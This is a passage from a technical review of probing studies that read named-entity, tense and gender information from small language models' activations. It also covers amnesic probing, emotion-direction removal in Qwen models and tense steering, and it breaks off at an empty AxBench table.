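EMBER and ToMMeR read the activations of base Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia models. Their scores show what small models can represent, but the scores might differ somewhat on instruction-tuned versions.

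### When the rest of the name comes later

A left-to-right model processes "Washington" before "Post" in the sentence "Two Washington Post reporters met Jordan Lee." The table follows the sentence one token at a time, treating each word as one token. The second column gives the entity type a reader might reasonably choose from the words so far.

| Latest token | Likely type so far | Correct label | Name that ends just before this token |
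| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | none | outside | |
| Washington | place | starts an organisation | |
| Post | organisation | continues the organisation | |
| reporters | none | outside | Washington Post |
| met | none | outside | |
| Jordan | person or place | starts a person | |
| Lee | person | continues the person | |
| . | none | outside | Jordan Lee |

In the phrase "Washington Post reporters", a probe that labels each token separately would label "Washington" as a place and "Post" as an organisation. This counts as two false detections and one missed name, although both labels are reasonable. At "reporters", EMBER detects that the name "Washington Post" is complete and copies the type at "Post" back to "Washington". On the CoNLL-2003 validation texts, this kind of correction raised the F1 of GPT-2 XL from 71 to 90 percent.

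The delay doesn't remove every early mistake. In an example that begins "Paul Atreides is the protagonist", EMBER reported "Paul" as a complete name when the model reached "Atreides". One token later, it replaced this with "Paul Atreides".

Sometimes the words that determine an entity's type come after its full name. EMBER classified "Harry Potter" as a person in "Harry Potter is a book title" and as a work of art in "The book is titled Harry Potter". A probe on the name's activations cannot reliably classify it correctly in the first sentence, because the model computes those activations before it processes "book".

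One remedy is to let tokens draw on later words. In *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, Dukić and Šnajder (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the next size up, to label each token. With normal attention, which blocks later words, the model reached an F1 of 74.4 percent on CoNLL-2003. Removing this restriction in the middle half of the layers raised F1 to 92.0 percent, and removing it in every layer raised it to 90.8 percent. In the same data, 59 percent of the grammatical links involving names run to later words. However, removing the restriction didn't help a model with 68 million parameters, and it changes the model's computation, so a probe would no longer read the original activations.

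Repeating the text avoids that problem, because every token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy. When the model reaches "Washington" again, it has already read "Post". *Just Pass Twice* (Ewais, Hashish and Ali, 2026) used this method with Qwen3-4B, training small adapters inside the model and a classifier on its last layer that compares each token with a written definition of each entity type. On seven datasets held out from training, average F1 rose from 55.7 percent with one copy of the text to 70.9 percent with two. These results come from the last layer of a modified model, but a probe on the intermediate layers of an unchanged model could use repeated text in the same way.

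### New names and shared names

EMBER does much worse on new names. With GPT-2 XL, it scored 35 percent on WNUT2017, a collection of noisy online text chosen to test novel and emerging entities, compared with 85 percent on CoNLL-2003. Detection and typing both got worse, and F1 for types fell from 95 to 61 percent even with correct boundaries. Slang and irregular spelling probably account for part of the drop. Even a fine-tuned system that Popovič and Färber cite reached only 60 percent on the full task.

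Unfamiliar names aren't always hard to classify by type. On BC5CDR, a collection of medical texts, classification reached 99 percent when the correct entity boundaries were given, but detection reached only 75 percent. BC5CDR labels only chemicals and diseases, which a model can often tell apart by the word's form or context.

Rare names could also be harder for oracles. In one attempt to reconstruct a text from a single activation, a model changed the surname Snow to Swan. An oracle that recovers names this imprecisely could still distinguish London from Baghdad, but it might fail to choose correctly between two rare surnames that look alike.

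The name "Georgia" can refer to a country or an American state, so identifying which one is meant requires context. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested whether activations group mentions by the thing they refer to. They repeated each sentence and read the activations at the last token of the name in the second copy. On a scale where 1 is perfect grouping, Llama-2-7B's score for names with several possible referents rose from 0.38 at the embeddings to 0.87 at layer 8, a quarter of the way through the model. Mentions of the two Georgias were mixed together at the embeddings but formed separate groups by layer 8.

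Sakata and colleagues first reduced each activation to 20 numbers with a method that uses the entity labels to choose the most useful directions. This may have made the groups look cleaner than they are. Their comparison with one fixed vector per name can't be used to measure this effect, because every "Georgia" has the same vector and no method could separate them. All but one of their models had at least 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how early this separation occurs in a 1B or 3B model.

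Like those fixed vectors, a list of known names can't tell the two Georgias apart, and it can't find a name that isn't on it. It can still label many names correctly, because many names recur and usually have the same type. As a rough indication, the BERT probe of Cao, Sanh and Rush reached an F1 of 53.3 percent on the fully random copy of the model, where it could do little more than learn which words were names in its training data.

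EMBER's 86 percent should therefore be compared with the score of a name list built from the same training articles and run on the same test articles, not with zero. Reporting both scores separately for names on the list and names not on it would show how much Llama-3.2-3B adds.

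## Tense and gender

Single words often indicate tense or gender. The ending of "walked" marks a past form, and "she" nearly always refers to a woman or a girl. A probe can therefore score well on either property by recognising a few common words. The task is harder when a word is ambiguous, as "put" is between past and present, or when it suggests the wrong gender, as "George" does in "George Eliot".

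### Verb endings in two small models

Li and Subramani probed 25 models, 19 of them on English. Two are small and instruction-tuned, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. At each layer, they read the activation at a single noun, verb or adjective in a sentence. They trained some classifiers to identify the word's inflection from eight options, including plural, comparative and past, and others to identify its base form, which is the same for "walk" and "walked". They tried a linear classifier and a nonlinear one with a hidden layer of 64 units.

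The control task follows Hewitt and Liang and gives each distinct word form a random label. The table shows percent accuracy on test words at five depths. The random-label figures are the inflection accuracy minus the published selectivity.

| Model and task | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen: inflection, linear | 91.0 | 95.7 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen: random labels, linear | 72.1 | 48.3 | 36.3 | 40.8 | 41.1 |
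| Qwen: base form, linear | 87.6 | 76.8 | 59.0 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Qwen: base form, nonlinear | 85.2 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 81.2 |
| Gemma: inflection, linear | 91.7 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 96.0 |
| Gemma: random labels, linear | 70.7 | 45.4 | 36.6 | 48.5 | 43.8 |
| Gemma: base form, linear | 90.4 | 80.2 | 66.7 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| Gemma: base form, nonlinear | 89.0 | 87.4 | 73.1 | 83.1 | 50.8 |

All ten inflection scores lie between 91 and 98 percent, but accuracy on random labels differs widely between layers. At the bottom of the Qwen model, a linear probe got 72 percent of the random labels right, so it could have reached much of its 91 percent on inflection by memorizing which label goes with which word. Halfway up, random-label accuracy drops to 36 percent, while inflection accuracy is 94 percent. The mid-depth result is therefore much better evidence that the model represents "past" as something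 different verbs have in common.

The linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the base form falls from 88 to 59 percent by the middle of the Qwen model. The information is still there, because the nonlinear classifier gets 88 percent at the same depth. In Gemma, the nonlinear classifier recovers much less of the loss. Li and Subramani point out that there are far more base forms than inflections, so part of the gap between the two tasks may exist because identifying the base form is harder. That can't explain the decline with depth, since the number of options is the same at every layer.

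For inflection, the nonlinear classifier improves little on the linear one. In the Qwen model it scores 92.8 percent at mid-depth, slightly below the linear classifier, and only 59.8 percent at the bottom of the network. It probably trained badly there, because a nonlinear classifier should be able to approximate a linear boundary. Linear classifiers tend to be more selective across models, but in this Qwen model the nonlinear classifier has a mid-depth selectivity of 62.9 points, compared with 58.1 for the linear one.

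The linear probes correctly labelled 94.5 percent of the past forms in Qwen and 97.3 percent in Gemma, averaged over all layers. They were less accurate on third-person forms such as "walks", at 77.4 and 91.3 percent. These forms make up only 2.6 percent of the data, and their "-s" ending also marks plural nouns, which may add to the errors.

These labels describe word forms rather than a full tense system. The only verb labels are base, third person and past. "Walk" has the same form in "they walk" and "to walk", and Li and Subramani did not examine such cases separately. No label marks the future, which English usually expresses with a separate word such as "will".

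Earlier comparisons of base and tuned models left open whether instruction tuning affects how well a probe can read verb endings. These results suggest that it has very little effect, at least when a researcher trains a new probe for each version. For both Qwen and Gemma, inflection accuracy in the tuned version is within two points of the base version at all five depths.

In the middle layers of the Qwen model, a single direction accounts for at least 90 percent of the variance in the activations, because a few coordinates take values up to about 8,000. Inflection is still easy to read from the other directions. But a researcher who first compressed the activations to their directions of greatest variance, a common way to save computation, could lose most of that information.

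Inflection in other languages depends more on the layers above the embedding. In the same Qwen model, a linear classifier's accuracy on inflection rises from 74.5 to 92.8 percent in German and from 71.9 to 86.9 percent in Turkish between the bottom layer and a quarter of the way up. In English it rises by less than 5 points. This is probably because the tokenizer splits more German and Turkish words into pieces. Li and Subramani read only the last piece, so information from the rest of the word has to reach it through attention.

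### The tense of a whole sentence

The label in an oracle question such as "Is this statement in the present tense?" applies to the whole sentence. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied sentence labels in two models of the next size up, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They distinguished tense (past, present or future) from aspect, which describes how an event unfolds. "She drives her car" and "She is driving her car" are both present tense, but the second has progressive aspect. English combines three tenses with four aspects, giving twelve forms.

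The researchers trained on 1,543 sentences, each with one unambiguous combination of tense and aspect. Some forms had fewer than ten examples in the original newspaper text, so the researchers used GPT-4o to write more. For each layer, they summed the activations of all the tokens, divided the sum by the square root of the number of tokens, and trained a logistic regression on the result. They tested these regressions on 281 sentences from a separate collection.

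| Model | Tense F1 | Aspect F1 | Combined F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

These scores are for the best layer. The probes for tense and aspect already scored above 0.90 on the embeddings, where the summed vector depends only on which tokens the sentence contains. Words such as "will", "has" and "drove" are enough to identify the tense or aspect of most sentences. Context helps more with the combined label, which often depends on several words together, as in "has been driving".

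A perfect score on unambiguous sentences is therefore weak evidence of what the model adds. Klerings and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence from the geometry of the activations. In the Llama model, the direction from past to future was almost at right angles to the direction from perfect to progressive, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. If the model had only memorised a single list of word combinations, there would be no particular reason to expect this. But the angle could also arise because English marks tense and aspect with largely different words.

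### Verb form and the time meant

In "The train leaves tomorrow", the verb is in the present tense but the departure is in the future. Grammatical labels record the verb's tense. Someone who wants to know whether an event has happened yet needs the time of the event, which can differ from the tense in several ways.

| Sentence | Verb form | Time of the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The train left yesterday. | past | past |
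| The train leaves tomorrow. | present | future |
| If the train left tomorrow, we would miss it. | past | future |
| So yesterday this man walks up to me. | present | past |

Klerings and colleagues define tense as the time an event occurs, but their labels record grammatical form. The two agree in most ordinary sentences, so a probe trained on these labels could have learned either one or a mixture, and its accuracy on similar sentences would be the same in each case.

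Sentences like the last three in the table can show whether a probe tracks verb tense or the time of the event. If a probe trained on ordinary sentences labels "The train leaves tomorrow" as present, it is tracking the verb. If it labels the sentence as future, it may be tracking the time of departure, or it may just give the word "tomorrow" a large weight. One way to check is to put the same sentence after two different contexts, as suggested earlier for sarcasm. For example, "The train leaves at nine" could follow either "Here is the plan for tomorrow" or "Here is what happens every day". If the probe is applied only to the activations of that sentence, any reliable difference in its labels must come from context that the model has carried forward.

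Ambiguous verb forms allow a similar test at a single word. In "Yesterday they put the books away" and "Every day they put the books away", the embedding of "put" is the same, so a probe at layer 0 can't do better than chance on balanced pairs. An above-chance score at a middle layer would show that the activation at "put" contains information about its context. The time word must come before the verb, because in "They put the books away yesterday" the activation at "put" cannot reflect a word that comes later.

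### How "yesterday" can answer for the verb

Karvonen and colleagues built the tense questions for their oracles from two public datasets, an English tense dataset and one with part-of-speech tags. In their example, "They played soccer yesterday", the oracle can use either the verb or the time word as a clue, depending on which activation is chosen.

Most of these questions come with one activation, drawn from the last few tokens of the text. If it comes from "yesterday", it may still contain much of that word's own embedding, and the oracle can answer "no" without any information about "played". If it comes from "soccer", which precedes the time word, the oracle has to rely on information the model carried forward from the verb. The same sentence can therefore test either word recognition or the use of context, depending on which token the activation comes from.

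An oracle needs the time word in "They put the books away yesterday", where it is the only evidence of tense. But a correct answer about "They played soccer yesterday" doesn't show that the oracle used the verb, since "yesterday" also indicates the past tense.

A simple check is to replace the time word, as in "They played soccer together", which is about the same length and leaves only the verb to indicate tense. Changing the verb to give "They play soccer together" should then reverse the answer. The 35B oracle described earlier scored 96.2 percent on tense, but without separate results for sentences with and without time words, that score could come from either the time word or the verb. A baseline that uses a short list of time words, auxiliary verbs and past forms would also be fairer than chance.

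### Four things called gender

A question about tense is at least always about the verb, but questions about gender can be about quite different things. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, explains that the word originally referred to classes of nouns in linguistics, and that feminist scholars have used it since the mid-1970s for the social organisation of relations between the sexes. In its modern sense it covers a person's identity and how they express it, as well as how society perceives them and what it expects of them. A yes/no label for "male" captures only a small part of this, and it has no good value for someone who is neither a man nor a woman.

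For reading activations, it helps to separate four kinds of evidence or target.

| Kind | Example | What a reader has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pronoun in the text | She wrote seven novels. | what "she" refers to |
| Usual gender of a name | Margaret wrote seven novels. | who usually has this name |
| Gender of a known person | George Eliot wrote seven novels. | that Eliot was a woman |
| Grammatical gender | French *la table* | the class of the noun |

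The first three concern a person. A word search is enough for the pronoun case, and a list of first names is usually enough for the second. The third requires knowing about the individual when the name is misleading or unfamiliar. George Eliot was a woman and Evelyn Waugh was a man, so relying on typical first names would give the wrong gender for both.

Grammatical gender is different from a person's gender. The French noun *table* is feminine, though a table is neither male nor female. The two can also conflict, as in the German word for "girl", *Mädchen*, which is neuter, and the French *sentinelle*, which is feminine even when the sentry is a man. Grammar can still provide evidence about people. A French speaker who writes "je suis contente" ("I am happy") uses the feminine form of the adjective, which shows how she refers to herself without a third-person pronoun. A probe trained on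 nouns such as *table* would test knowledge of French vocabulary, and its accuracy would not show whether the model represents a person's gender.

### A biography and a bare name

The oracle questions about gender mix these kinds of evidence. The training data come from the Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification collection. In the example Karvonen and colleagues print, the text describes Max Landis as a comic book writer, lists three of his works and ends "This text is about Max Landis."

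This text contains no pronouns, but an oracle could answer from the first name, from facts about Landis that the target model learned in training, or from an association between men and comic books. The full name also appears at the very end of the text, close to where most of the activations come from. An oracle that can recover "Max" from an activation there needs little else to answer this item.

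Their held-out gender task contains even less text. One item consists only of the name "Margaret of Clisson" and the question "Is this person a male?" The first name is enough to answer the question, so the target model doesn't need to know that she was a medieval Breton noblewoman. The item tests whether the oracle can apply what it learned from short biographies to a bare name.

In the earlier experiment with invented people, a verbalizer named the country that fitted a person's name instead of the one the model had learned. An oracle could easily make the same error with gender. The researcher could divide the historical figures into three groups: those with a typical first name, those with an unfamiliar or ambiguous one, and those, such as Evelyn Waugh, whose name suggests the wrong gender. Only the third group distinguishes knowledge of the person from a guess based on the name. If the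 target model correctly states the gender of someone in this group when asked directly, but the oracle gets it wrong, the oracle has probably relied on the name.

### Attention to gendered words

*Bias in Bios* is a collection of short online biographies labeled with each person's occupation and gender. EleutherAI used it in the comparison of pooling methods described earlier, with activations from three layers of Gemma 2B and three of Gemma 2 2B. EleutherAI also published the texts on which an attention probe responded most strongly, with the weight the probe gave each token. The earlier finding that a probe with a single set of weights attends to gender-related words is based on these texts.

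Attention to words such as "she" or "his" makes sense if the probe was trained to predict gender. If it was trained to predict occupation, this attention would mean that it used gender as a clue to whether someone is a nurse or a surgeon, a stereotype that improves accuracy. EleutherAI's post does not specify which label the probe predicted or how much of the weight fell on gendered words.

Even for a gender label, the weights show only which tokens the evidence came from. The activation at "she" contains the embedding of "she", so a probe that gives that token most of the weight may be doing little more than detecting the word. Retraining the probe on biographies with the pronouns and titles removed would show how much gender information remains in the names and the rest of the text. A word-count classifier trained on the same edited texts would provide the baseline.

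### The gender of the user

A model may also pick up clues about the person it is chatting with. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes for several user attributes on LLaMa2Chat, a larger model whose activations contain 5,120 numbers. The researchers trained a separate logistic regression at each layer, using synthetic conversations and keeping 20 percent of them for validation. To read gender, they added the start of a chatbot reply, "I think the gender of this user is", after the user's last message and took the activation at the last token of that text.

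Accuracy was high and generally increased with depth. The paper takes the increase as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the text of the conversation. This inference is weak. Every conversation ends with the same added words, so the embedding at "is" is identical for all users. Accuracy would therefore rise from chance even if the model only copied a single phrase, such as "my husband", to that position.

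The added words also prompt the model for the answer, so late readings may reflect the reply it is about to give rather than an estimate it would have formed during an ordinary conversation. The emotion prompts described earlier have the same problem.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used the same added sentence after users' introductions, only some of which explicitly stated the user's demographic group. In every model tested, the probes reached 100 percent accuracy for every attribute before the second half of the layers. When a user has written "I am a woman", a perfect score requires only that the model carry that information to the final token. The study then applied the probes after the introduction and after one, three and six more rounds of conversation. This is a better use of the probes, because a change in their readings between rounds can reveal a shift that the introduction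 alone doesn't explain.

Gender is much harder to infer from real conversations than from introductions, where scores were perfect. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested whether Kimi, a large language model, could infer users' gender from conversations in the PRISM dataset. Kimi reached an F1 of 58.6 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing and 49.8 percent for the stronger baseline. The paper also trained linear probes on last-token activations in Gemma and Llama models, but these probes beat the baselines only in some of the later layers.

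Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to interpret such differences. The paper compares a probe's score $s$ with two others. The floor $f$ is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already achieves, such as word counts. The ceiling $c$ is the best score achievable from the full input. The space between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers the share

$$U = \frac{s-f}{c-f}.$$

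Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gender probe is 96 percent accurate and the ceiling is 99 percent. If word counts alone reach 95 percent, the probe recovers only a quarter of the headroom between that floor and the ceiling. If they reach only 50 percent, which is chance, it recovers 94 percent. Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on the demographics of a model's users, using a floor computed from the text alone. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. A high score for user gender can therefore count as evidence that the model has formed a representation of the user only when it is compared with such a floor.

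The same calculation also helps prevent the opposite mistake. Garg trained small transformers on a statistical task and found that a probe's score, measured as the share of variance explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a different kind of data because that data contained less information about the answer. The share of headroom the probe recovered hardly changed, going from 78 to 82 percent. Lower scores on real conversations may likewise mean that users reveal less about their gender there, not that the model represents it less well. The ceiling is hard to estimate, however. If the reader used to estimate it misses something in the text, the estimate will be too low and the probe will look better than it is.

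Some of what a model infers about its user is stereotype. In one example from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions liking the gym and heavy weights and asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves. The model's answer includes "gender = Male". The researchers traced which neurons (single units in the network) contributed to this answer. One of these neurons, in the first layer, responds to the word "gender" in the fact box, so part of the trace reflects the field the model has to fill in rather than evidence about the user. A probe that reads "male" from such a conversation might accurately capture the model's guess and still be wrong about the user.

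In the test with secretly trained Gemma-2-9B models, described earlier, the prompts contain no hint of the user's gender, so guesses based on the text alone would be right 50 percent of the time. The models had learned the user's gender from first-person questions whose answers consistently suited one gender. Ordinary chat made up 90 percent of the training data.

### When the pronoun and the stereotype disagree

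Most biographies of nurses use "she", so a gender probe can score well by detecting either the pronoun or the occupation. None of the studies above separates the two by testing sentences in which the pronoun contradicts the occupational stereotype, although a small set of such sentences would be enough.

| Sentence | Stereotype | Pronoun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nurse finished her shift. | female | female |
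| The nurse finished his shift. | female | male |
| The mechanic finished his shift. | male | male |
| The mechanic finished her shift. | male | female |

The position of the reading matters even more for gender than for tense. At "nurse", the model has processed only "The nurse", so the activations at that word are identical in the first two sentences. If a probe predicts "female" there, it has picked up the stereotype. At "shift", the model has also processed the pronoun, and a reading of the person's gender should match it.

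The probe could learn occupational gender stereotypes from its own training data. If nearly all the nurses in its training texts are women, it will learn to treat any sign of nursing in the activation as evidence that the person is female. It may then label a male nurse as female even when the model represents his gender correctly. Training on sentences in which each occupation appears equally often with "his" and "her" removes that correlation.

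Suppose that, after such training, a probe at "shift" is right for 99 percent of the sentences in which pronoun and stereotype agree and 85 percent of those in which they conflict (both numbers are invented). A classifier that counts words would score 100 percent on both, since the pronoun always indicates the person's gender. The probe would do worse than this text-only baseline, but its extra mistakes on the conflicting sentences would suggest that the model's activations mix the person's gender with expectations about the job, at least along the direction that the probe reads.

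The same sentences would work for testing an oracle with the question "Am I reading about a male person here?" A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the oracle is a language model and could introduce the stereotype when it answers. Training a probe on the same activations would help locate the error. If the probe predicts "male" for the male nurse and the oracle answers "no", the activation contains the right information and the oracle has failed to report it.

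## Whether the model uses the information that can be read

When a probe correctly labels the male nurse, his gender can be read from the activation, but the model might write the same reply without that information. To check, researchers change the activation partway through the computation and compare the outputs.

### Readable but unused

Later layers don't necessarily use all the information in the residual stream. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first is higher for positive texts, and every later layer uses only the second. A probe that puts all its weight on the first number classifies sentiment perfectly, yet changing that number has no effect on the output. The probe is trained to predict sentiment labels and the model is trained to predict text, so they need not rely on the same direction.

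Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found what looks like such a case in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who is to leave, although Mary's name is nearer to the verb. On questions about such sentences in English, Chinese and German, the model preferred the right person only 25 percent of the time, well below chance, while the best linear probe on its activations was right 90 percent of the time. The model's answers were consistent with choosing the nearest noun, even though its activations contained enough information to do better.

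The numbers are rough, because there were only 24 such sentences and the probe's score is the best over many layers and token combinations. The probe may also have learned that "promised" goes with one answer and "told" with the other, without the model having computed who leaves. The gap was much smaller in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model's answers averaged 51 percent correct over all 48 sentences and two question formats, and the best probe scored 62.5 percent.

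### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activation and then running the rest of the model. The method trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and trains a new probe on what is left. It repeats this until no linear probe predicts the property better than always guessing the most common label.

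Deleting one direction is simple. If $q$ is a vector of length 1, then $q \cdot h$ is the amount of the activation $h$ that lies along it, and subtracting that amount gives

$$h' = h - (q \cdot h)\,q.$$

For $h = (5, 0)$ and $q = (0.6, 0.8)$, the amount is 3, so the result is $(5,0) - (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, -2.4)$. A probe that reads only along $q$ now gets zero for every text. To delete several directions, the researcher puts perpendicular unit vectors that span them into the columns of a matrix $Q$:

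$$h' = h - \beta\, Q Q^\top h.$$

With $\beta = 1$ the removal is complete, and smaller values remove only a fraction. The size of the change relative to the activation, measured in squared lengths, is

$$\frac{\beta^2 \lVert Q^\top h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

In the example this is 9/25, or 36 percent. Removing half as much ($\beta = 0.5$) reduces it to 9 percent.

Any damage to an activation can worsen a model's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They tested both removals on the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word at each position.

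| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction, unmodified | After random removal | After removing the property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named-entity labels | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

A probe could read phrase starts far better than guessing, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. For named entities, the probe's lead over guessing was much smaller, but removing the information lowered accuracy by 11 points, compared with 1.4 for removing random directions. So BERT seems to use entity information when it predicts words, at least at this layer. This test was odd because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing entity information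 still lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 48.4 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 56.9 percent.

The effects of large removals are hard to interpret. In the last row, deleting 738 random directions out of 768 is enough to wreck the model, which leaves little room to measure any further damage from losing grammatical roles.

### Emotion directions in two Qwen models

Only Khan and colleagues have tested one of the four properties this way in small instruction-tuned models while controlling for the size of the change. They used layer 14 of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and layer 18 of the 3B version, both at mid-depth.

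The direction for each of eight emotions is the average activation for that emotion in Reddit comments minus the average for the other seven. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. A probe given only a text's scores along these directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.66 percent accuracy for the 0.5B model and 90.70 percent for the 3B model, within about three points of a probe given the whole activation. With seven random directions instead, accuracy was 53 and 54 percent.

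The researchers then deleted the emotion directions from every token of 600 tweets, half of them positive, and asked each model for the sentiment. Accuracy fell from 87.2 to 77.8 percent in the smaller model and from 87.5 to 77.8 percent in the larger one. Deleting seven random directions lowered accuracy by only 0.8 and 0.5 points, respectively.

That comparison is biased in favor of the emotion directions, because removing them changes the activations more than removing random directions does. In the smaller model, seven random directions out of 896 contain on average 7/896, or 0.78 percent, of an activation's squared length. Directions computed from real activations tend to point where activations are large. The emotion directions contained 4.66 percent in the smaller model and 8.10 percent in the larger one, about 6 and 23 times as much as the random ones. Removing that much could disrupt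 the later layers regardless of what information was lost.

Khan and colleagues therefore scaled down the emotion removal for each text until it changed the activations by the same amount as the random removal. They repeated this with 50 sets of random directions. They also ran the test on film-review sentences from SST-2.

| Model | Texts | Unmodified (%) | Random removal (%) | Matched emotion removal (%) | Extra loss (points) | Adjusted p-value |
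| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | tweets | 87.17 | 86.39 | 84.00 | 2.39 | 0.002 |
| 3B | tweets | 87.50 | 87.04 | 85.94 | 1.10 | 0.042 |
| 0.5B | SST-2 | 90.00 | 89.81 | 89.15 | 0.66 | 0.298 |
| 3B | SST-2 | 81.67 | 81.70 | 81.14 | 0.57 | 0.110 |

The p-values need adjusting because there were eight comparisons, counting a second version of the emotion directions. With eight independent tests at the 5 percent level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34 percent. Holm's method compensates by multiplying the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on. After this adjustment, both tweet results in the table are still significant, but neither SST-2 result is. The 3B tweet result is borderline because a stricter adjusted interval, from −0.25 to 2.31 points, includes zero. The researchers had already looked at these 600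 tweets in earlier stages, and they treat all the results as exploratory.

The extra losses, which look small next to a probe accuracy of 90 percent, don't measure everything the emotion directions contribute. The size of a change grows with $\beta^2$, so the average figures imply that matching left $\beta$ at about 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, with most of the emotion component still in place. The matched test compares equal amounts of change and shows that the model is more sensitive to changes along the emotion directions. Full removal comes closer to testing what the model would do without those directions, but it has no control of equal size.

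A better control for full removal would delete seven directions that account for as much of the activation but are unrelated to emotion, such as directions for topic. Khan and colleagues suggest controls based on real activations for future work. Even that control wouldn't show that the effect is specific to emotion rather than sentiment. On tweets, the emotion directions contain 57 to 59 percent of the squared length of the direction that separates positive from negative texts, so removing them also removes much of the sentiment direction.

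After full removal of the emotion directions, both models were still right on 78 percent of tweets, far above chance. Some sentiment information lies outside those directions. The edit may also have missed some because it changed only the tweet's tokens at one layer. By layer 14, attention could already have copied sentiment information to the template tokens after the tweet, where the model starts its answer.

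### Steering tense

Steering adds a direction to the activation instead of removing one. It works well for tense in models of the next size up. Klerings and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write any sentence, and added a past, present or future direction at the last token before each new word. The models produced an intact sentence in the chosen tense 94 and 96 percent of the time, respectively. Steering grammatical aspect worked 66 and 51 percent of the time.

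Steering succeeded less often when the task called for a tense other than the one being steered toward. If the prompt showed the model how to repeat sentences and then gave it one in the past tense, steering had to overcome the example as well. The best success rate for tense in such tasks was 73 percent. All these figures are for the best layer and steering strength found in a search, so they are somewhat optimistic.

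The edits often changed more than the tense. Without steering, Llama wrote about the sun shining in the sky. When steered towards the present tense, which the sentence already used, it wrote about a 25-year-old student in the United States. The effect also depended on where the edit was made. Adding the past-tense direction just before the verb changed "It is snowing" to "It was snowing", but adding it at the verb did nothing.

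These experiments show that later layers respond to the tense directions. They are weaker evidence that the model normally chooses its tense this way, because an added direction can be much stronger than anything in ordinary text. Barez and colleagues describe a third option, activation patching, which swaps activations between inputs that differ in the property, as Tigges and colleagues did with the sentiment component of film reviews, described earlier. A swap uses values the model itself computed, and tests whether the information the probe found is enough to produce the other answer.

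### The best detector is often a poor lever

A probe's weights often don't make a good steering direction, although they should if the probe has found the direction that the model uses. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared detection and steering in ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The small Qwen model among them, Qwen-3.5-2B, is a base model.

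Their detection score is the lowest of several measures of how well a direction separates, for example, male from female text and both from neutral text. The intervention score is the average change in the probability of the intended next word. For gender, that word is a pronoun such as "he", and for cities it is the country that completes a sentence like "Johnstown is in". An edit counted only if it left the model's general ability to predict text almost intact. The table gives both scores for Qwen-3.5-2B, detection first, multiplied by 100, so an intervention score of 34 means 34 percentage points of probability.

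| Source of the direction | Gender | Emotion | Country of a city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic probe | 100.0 / 0.9 | 92.1 / 0.2 | 100.0 / 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 100.0 / 2.0 | 71.2 / 0.8 | 100.0 / 8.0 |
| Activation gradients | 88.7 / 23.4 | 84.8 / 2.5 | 82.0 / 17.4 |
| Parameter gradients (GRADIEND) | 100.0 / 34.0 | 53.2 / 0.0 | 97.9 / 14.3 |

The probe detects gender perfectly, but its direction shifts the pronoun prediction by less than one point. The two gradient methods build a direction by calculating how a small change in each activation value or parameter would affect the prediction of "he" or "she", so these directions should be expected to shift it. GRADIEND also changes the model's parameters, so the activation-gradient row is the fairer comparison with the probe.

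Part of the gap arises because the probe and the difference of means learn from the activation at the pronoun itself, where "he" and "she" are easy to tell apart, while the edit has to act earlier, before the model has chosen the pronoun. Drechsel and Herbold tested how much this matters by choosing sparse autoencoder features from the position before the target word instead. The average intervention score rose only from 0.050 to 0.075, so position doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The gap also has exceptions. In Mistral-7B, the next size up, the logistic probe detected a city's country almost perfectly and changed the answer by 43 points, more than any other method listed for that task.

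*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, has similar results for an instruction-tuned model. It tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with 144 training examples each. Another language model gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives results for layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B.

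| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
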